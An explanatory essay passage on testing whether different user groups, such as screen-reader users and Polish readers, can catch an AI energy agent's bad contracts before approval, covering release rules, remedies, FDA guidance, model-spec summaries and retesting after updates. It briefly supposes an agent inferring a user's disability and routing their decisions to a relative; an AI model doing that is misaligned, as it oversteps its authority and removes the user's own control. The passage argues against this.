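For some groups, no realistic sample is large enough. A company may find only six deafblind customers who read braille. If all six stop the contract, a failure rate as high as 39% is still plausible. The company should keep their results separate from those of other disabled users, study each session closely, give each person several tasks, and have engineers check that the fee reaches the braille display before the "Approve" button does. A failure by even one of the six is good evidence of a problem. Because six successes are only weak evidence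 of safety, the company should choose the more cautious default for actions these customers can't easily reverse.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the energy agent chose an unsuitable contract in 60 of 1,000 trial runs, or 6 in 100. The company decides that at most 2 searches in 100 may end in a bad contract, so users must stop at least 4 of every 6 bad ones, or 67%. It rounds this up to 70% and also requires that users refuse no more than 20% of good contracts. Each participant sees one bad contract and one good one.

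| Group | Share of customers | Participants | Stopped the bad contract (95% interval) | Stopped the good contract (95% interval) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads English easily, own recent phone | 80% | 200 | 168, or 84% (78–88%) | 20, or 10% (7–15%) | Pass |
| Reads English easily, old shared phone | 12% | 100 | 81, or 81% (72–87%) | 11, or 11% (6–19%) | Pass |
| Reads Polish, little English | 6% | 40 | 30, or 75% (60–86%) | 5, or 12.5% (5–26%) | Undecided |
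| Uses a screen reader | 2% | 100 | 52, or 52% (42–62%) | 10, or 10% (6–17%) | Fail |
| All customers, weighted by share | 100% | 440 | 82% (78–87%) | 10% (7–14%) | Pass |

The interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A group passes if its whole interval is on the safe side of both limits and fails if a whole interval is on the wrong side of either. Otherwise it is undecided.

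Screen-reader users are worse than the largest group at telling the two contracts apart (a d′ of about 1.3, compared with 2.3). They refuse good contracts no more often than that group does, so they aren't just answering differently overall. The recordings show why, since 35 of the 48 people who let the bad contract through pressed "Approve" before the screen reader reached the fee.

The Polish readers' true rate could be 60%, even though their measured rate of 75% is above the 70% limit. If the measured rate stayed at 75%, the company would need more than 300 participants to show that the true rate was above 70%. Improving the prompt is probably cheaper. If a clearer version raises the result to 35 of 40, the interval becomes 74–95%, which is entirely above the limit, with the same number of participants.

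### Choosing a release rule

Under a rule based on the average, the company would release the agent to everyone. This rule has some merit, because a small improvement for the largest group could prevent more harm in total. In 100,000 searches, about 770 bad contracts would reach that group and about 58 would reach screen-reader users. But each screen-reader user would be three times as likely to get a bad contract as someone in the largest group. And even if screen-reader users never stopped a bad contract, the average share stopped would still be 81%.

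Judging the product by its worst group's result solves that problem but is sensitive to luck. If ten groups of 40 people all have a true success rate of 80%, there is a 36% chance that at least one will score below 70%. Testing more groups raises that chance, so the rule penalises companies that test more widely.

Comparing each group's interval with a minimum rate separates bad results from uncertain ones. This requires more participants. A group with a true rate of 80% needs about 150 people for an 80% chance of passing. Even then, ten such groups would all pass at the first attempt only 11% of the time. This is tolerable if an "undecided" result leads to more testing or a better design rather than rejection of the product. The company must list the groups in advance and count any it didn't test as undecided, or it could pass by leaving people out.

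This rule, together with a limit on total harm, seems the best of the three for critical actions. It goes beyond the FDA's approach of tracing every serious error to its cause and removing that cause if possible. That approach is still necessary, since a group could reach 70% even if one easily fixed fault caused most of its failures. But an approval prompt will never stop every mistake, so a company also has to set a limit on how many are acceptable.

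In the example, the company could release the search to all customers but stop the agent from accepting any contract with an exit fee. Customers who want such a contract can sign on the supplier's own website, which takes most people a minute or two, and nobody has to disclose a disability. The company shouldn't release automatic sign-up to everyone and promise to fix it for screen-reader users later. The FDA rejects such promises for medical devices when a design change could reduce the danger now. The company also shouldn't switch the feature off only for screen-reader users, because it would have to find out who they are and would then give them a worse product.

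### Remedies and retests

The repair should match the step that failed, and the retest should look for the new problem that the repair might cause.

| Remedy | Suits a group that | What the retest should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pauses before accepting | Understands the fee but runs out of time | How many good offers expire |
| The agent asks, "Might you move within two years?" | Knows something that the agent doesn't | Live runs that count missed and needless questions |
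| The agent explains the contract more plainly | Sees the fee but misreads it | Participants' own account of what approving will do, in each language |
| The interface presents the fee before "Approve" | Never sees or hears the fee | The same failure on participants' own devices, for every group that uses the prompt |
| Default permissions require approval for every contract | Has approved too much in advance | A second test after some weeks, with people's real settings |
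| An automated check blocks exit fees above a set amount | Misses a danger that a rule can describe | Thousands of runs without people, then a test of what users do after a block |
| A trusted second person also approves | Can't check alone and wants help | Both people together, and whether the second approves everything |
| The agent may not take the action | Still fails after other repairs | Attempts to get the same result by another route, and how people manage without the agent |

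Asking a question can be the most effective remedy because it lets the agent use the family's knowledge in the search before choosing anything. But it works only if the agent recognises when to ask. If the agent doesn't ask, users may assume there was nothing to decide, as they may when Morae doesn't pause.

An automated check may reduce the number of failures that users have to catch. If the agent and its check together let through only 1 bad contract in 100 searches, the company would meet its limit of 2 even if users stopped none of them. The required success rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the user. The company would still need to attend to the controls for more serious actions, where 1 failure in 100 would be far too many.

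A second person can protect a user who wants a check, but should see only the contract, not the rest of the account. The user should choose that person and be able to remove them. If a company involves a second person by default, it could expose someone with a controlling partner to a worse danger than a £400 fee.

Researchers should ask about problems even when participants succeed. In a hypothetical case in the FDA's guidance, three of five participants make the error of starting to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The other two make no error but find the same screen confusing, and all five suggest improvements. After a redesign, participants in a new test make no errors and have no complaints. For changes to a product already in use, the guidance also recommends showing people both versions and asking whether the new one could cause other difficulties. Researchers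 should make this comparison after the planted failure.

Some errors will persist however the interface is redesigned. In another of the FDA's examples, people know that they should disinfect a finger before a blood test but skip it because "that's just not how I do it". Under the guidance, the remaining risk is acceptable because a new interface probably wouldn't help and the benefits outweigh the risk. A company could reasonably accept some exit fees for the same reasons, but not a fee that most screen-reader users never heard.

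Every retest needs new participants. In the example, the company moves the fee to the start of the prompt, and 84 of 100 new screen-reader users stop the bad contract (76–90%). If their false stops stay within the limit and sighted users do as well as before, screen-reader users pass.

### How models should treat different users

Several of these remedies change what the model does, so the company also has to consider how the model's developer wants it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on this.

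OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the document's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another, care, as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

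A new part of the Spec covers what a model knows about its user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises it:

- The model shouldn't use a fact about someone merely because it has it, or treat a single request as a lasting preference.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.
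- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.
- It should answer questions about how it used personal context fully and accurately.

When a user seems about to make a mistake, the Spec also allows the model to point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but the model shouldn't act on its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For the energy agent, this means pointing out the fee and then accepting the family's answer.

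Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that Claude should by default treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public, and shouldn't guess someone's age from inconclusive signs. If a business tells Claude to answer only in formal English, a customer writes in French, and the purpose of the instruction is unclear, Claude might answer in both languages. But a business may also prevent users from changing the language. So a Polish reader could do well in a test of one company's agent and badly in a test of another's, even if both are built on the same model.

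The constitution asks Claude to volunteer information a user would probably want, unless other considerations outweigh this. A business may restrict what Claude discusses, but may not have it withhold information in a way that damages users' interests, and this limit should cover information about an exit fee. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid condescension, excessive warnings and needless questions during simple tasks.

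These documents are useful for setting the standard of a test, but they aren't evidence that a model meets it. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The exit fee is a harder case than changed bank details, because warning about every contract term would annoy most customers, while warning about too few would fail this family.

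### Adapting to users or letting them choose

An agent could try to work out what help each user needs. It might infer from slow replies, spelling mistakes or repeated requests for explanation that the user has a disability or little technical skill. The main argument for this is that it helps people who never open a settings menu or don't know that a better setting exists.

When an agent guesses that someone belongs to a particular group, it will often be wrong, because most people don't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers have a particular disability, and the agent correctly identifies 18 of them but also flags 5% of everyone else, which is 49 people. Almost three quarters of those flagged then don't have the disability. Some of the people wrongly flagged will get explanations they find insulting. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave less accurate answers to users described as less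 educated, so a wrong label could also lower the quality of the help.

A correct guess can also do harm, because it creates a record about someone's health that they never agreed to share. The agent might reveal it, for example by telling an energy supplier that the customer is blind. In the Spec's own example, reported by KIberblick, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it drafts to her colleagues mustn't disclose this. An agent that decides someone is confused might also start sending their decisions to a relative, taking away the choice that the controls were supposed to protect.

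Letting users choose avoids most of this. The settings can describe what they do, such as "Tell me the costs first" or "Always wait for my answer", with no mention of a diagnosis. But too few people may use them. In the worked example, 52% of screen-reader users stopped the contract with the old prompt and 84% with the new one. If the new prompt were optional and 30% turned it on, the overall rate would be

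0.3 × 84% + 0.7 × 52% ≈ 62%,

which still fails. At least 56% would have to turn it on to reach the company's minimum of 70%.

The safest version should therefore be the default for everyone whenever it barely inconveniences other users, such as stating the fee first. If a feature would inconvenience them more, such as a slower pace, the agent can offer it in response to what has just happened: "You asked me to repeat the costs. Should I always start with them?" The user can refuse, and the agent needs to remember only the preference. It can also follow settings that people have already chosen on their device, such as larger text, without storing a guess about why they chose them.

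Researchers need a separate test of how the agent adapts to a user's disability. As with second-language users, they can add a disability to the profile and compare which contracts the agent offers and which questions it asks. Differences in presentation may be welcome, but a person who mentions dyslexia shouldn't get a worse choice of contracts.

### What a report must disclose

The report should make clear who took part, what they had to supervise and how the company reached its decision. The FDA's outline for medical devices is a good basis. It covers the intended users and places of use, known problems, critical tasks and how the manufacturer chose them, training, the definition of success, every serious error with its cause, and the risk that remains.

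A report on an agent should add:

- the version of the model and the app, the permissions and settings, and whether the agent ran live or as a replay;
- how often the agent made the planted mistake by itself, and in how many runs;
- how the company recruited each group, how many people dropped out, and which groups it didn't test;
- counts for each group at all five steps, with false stops and intervals, and not just percentages;
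- the release rule and the planned comparisons, with the date when the company fixed them;
- every round of testing, including those that failed, and what changed between rounds.

The last item matters because a company could repeat a test on an unchanged product until a group passes by luck. The report should also explain any failure that the company blames on the test. The FDA accepts such explanations, but warns that if there are many, the test conditions may have been too unrealistic and the company may need to test again.

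### When an update requires a new test

Zhu and Cai say a result applies to a whole configured system, which consists of the model, the software around it, the environment where it acts, and the person or institution that gives it authority. A change in any of these can make an old result unreliable. A model update is the most obvious example, but a redesigned supplier website or a launch in Poland could matter just as much.

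Testing people again after every update would be impractical and is often unnecessary. The company can begin with runs that need no participants. About 720 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the agent's failure rate from 6% to 10%. Engineers should also compare the prompts from both versions.

If those checks find no important change, the company can keep the old results and record why. It needs a new test with people if the update does any of the following:

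- changes the wording, order or timing of a prompt, or the way to stop the agent;
- makes the agent ask less often, or remember permissions for longer;
- allows a new critical action;
- produces a new kind of failure, or makes an old one harder to notice;
- brings in a user group that earlier tests left out.

The test can be limited to what changed. New Polish wording needs testing with Polish readers, while a new stop button needs testing with every group that will use it. Giving the agent more freedom should require the strongest evidence. Zhu and Cai propose letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that people or systems can detect its failures, recover safely and keep control. A lower failure rate would support part of the case for more freedom, but the company would still have to show that each user group can stop the remaining failures.
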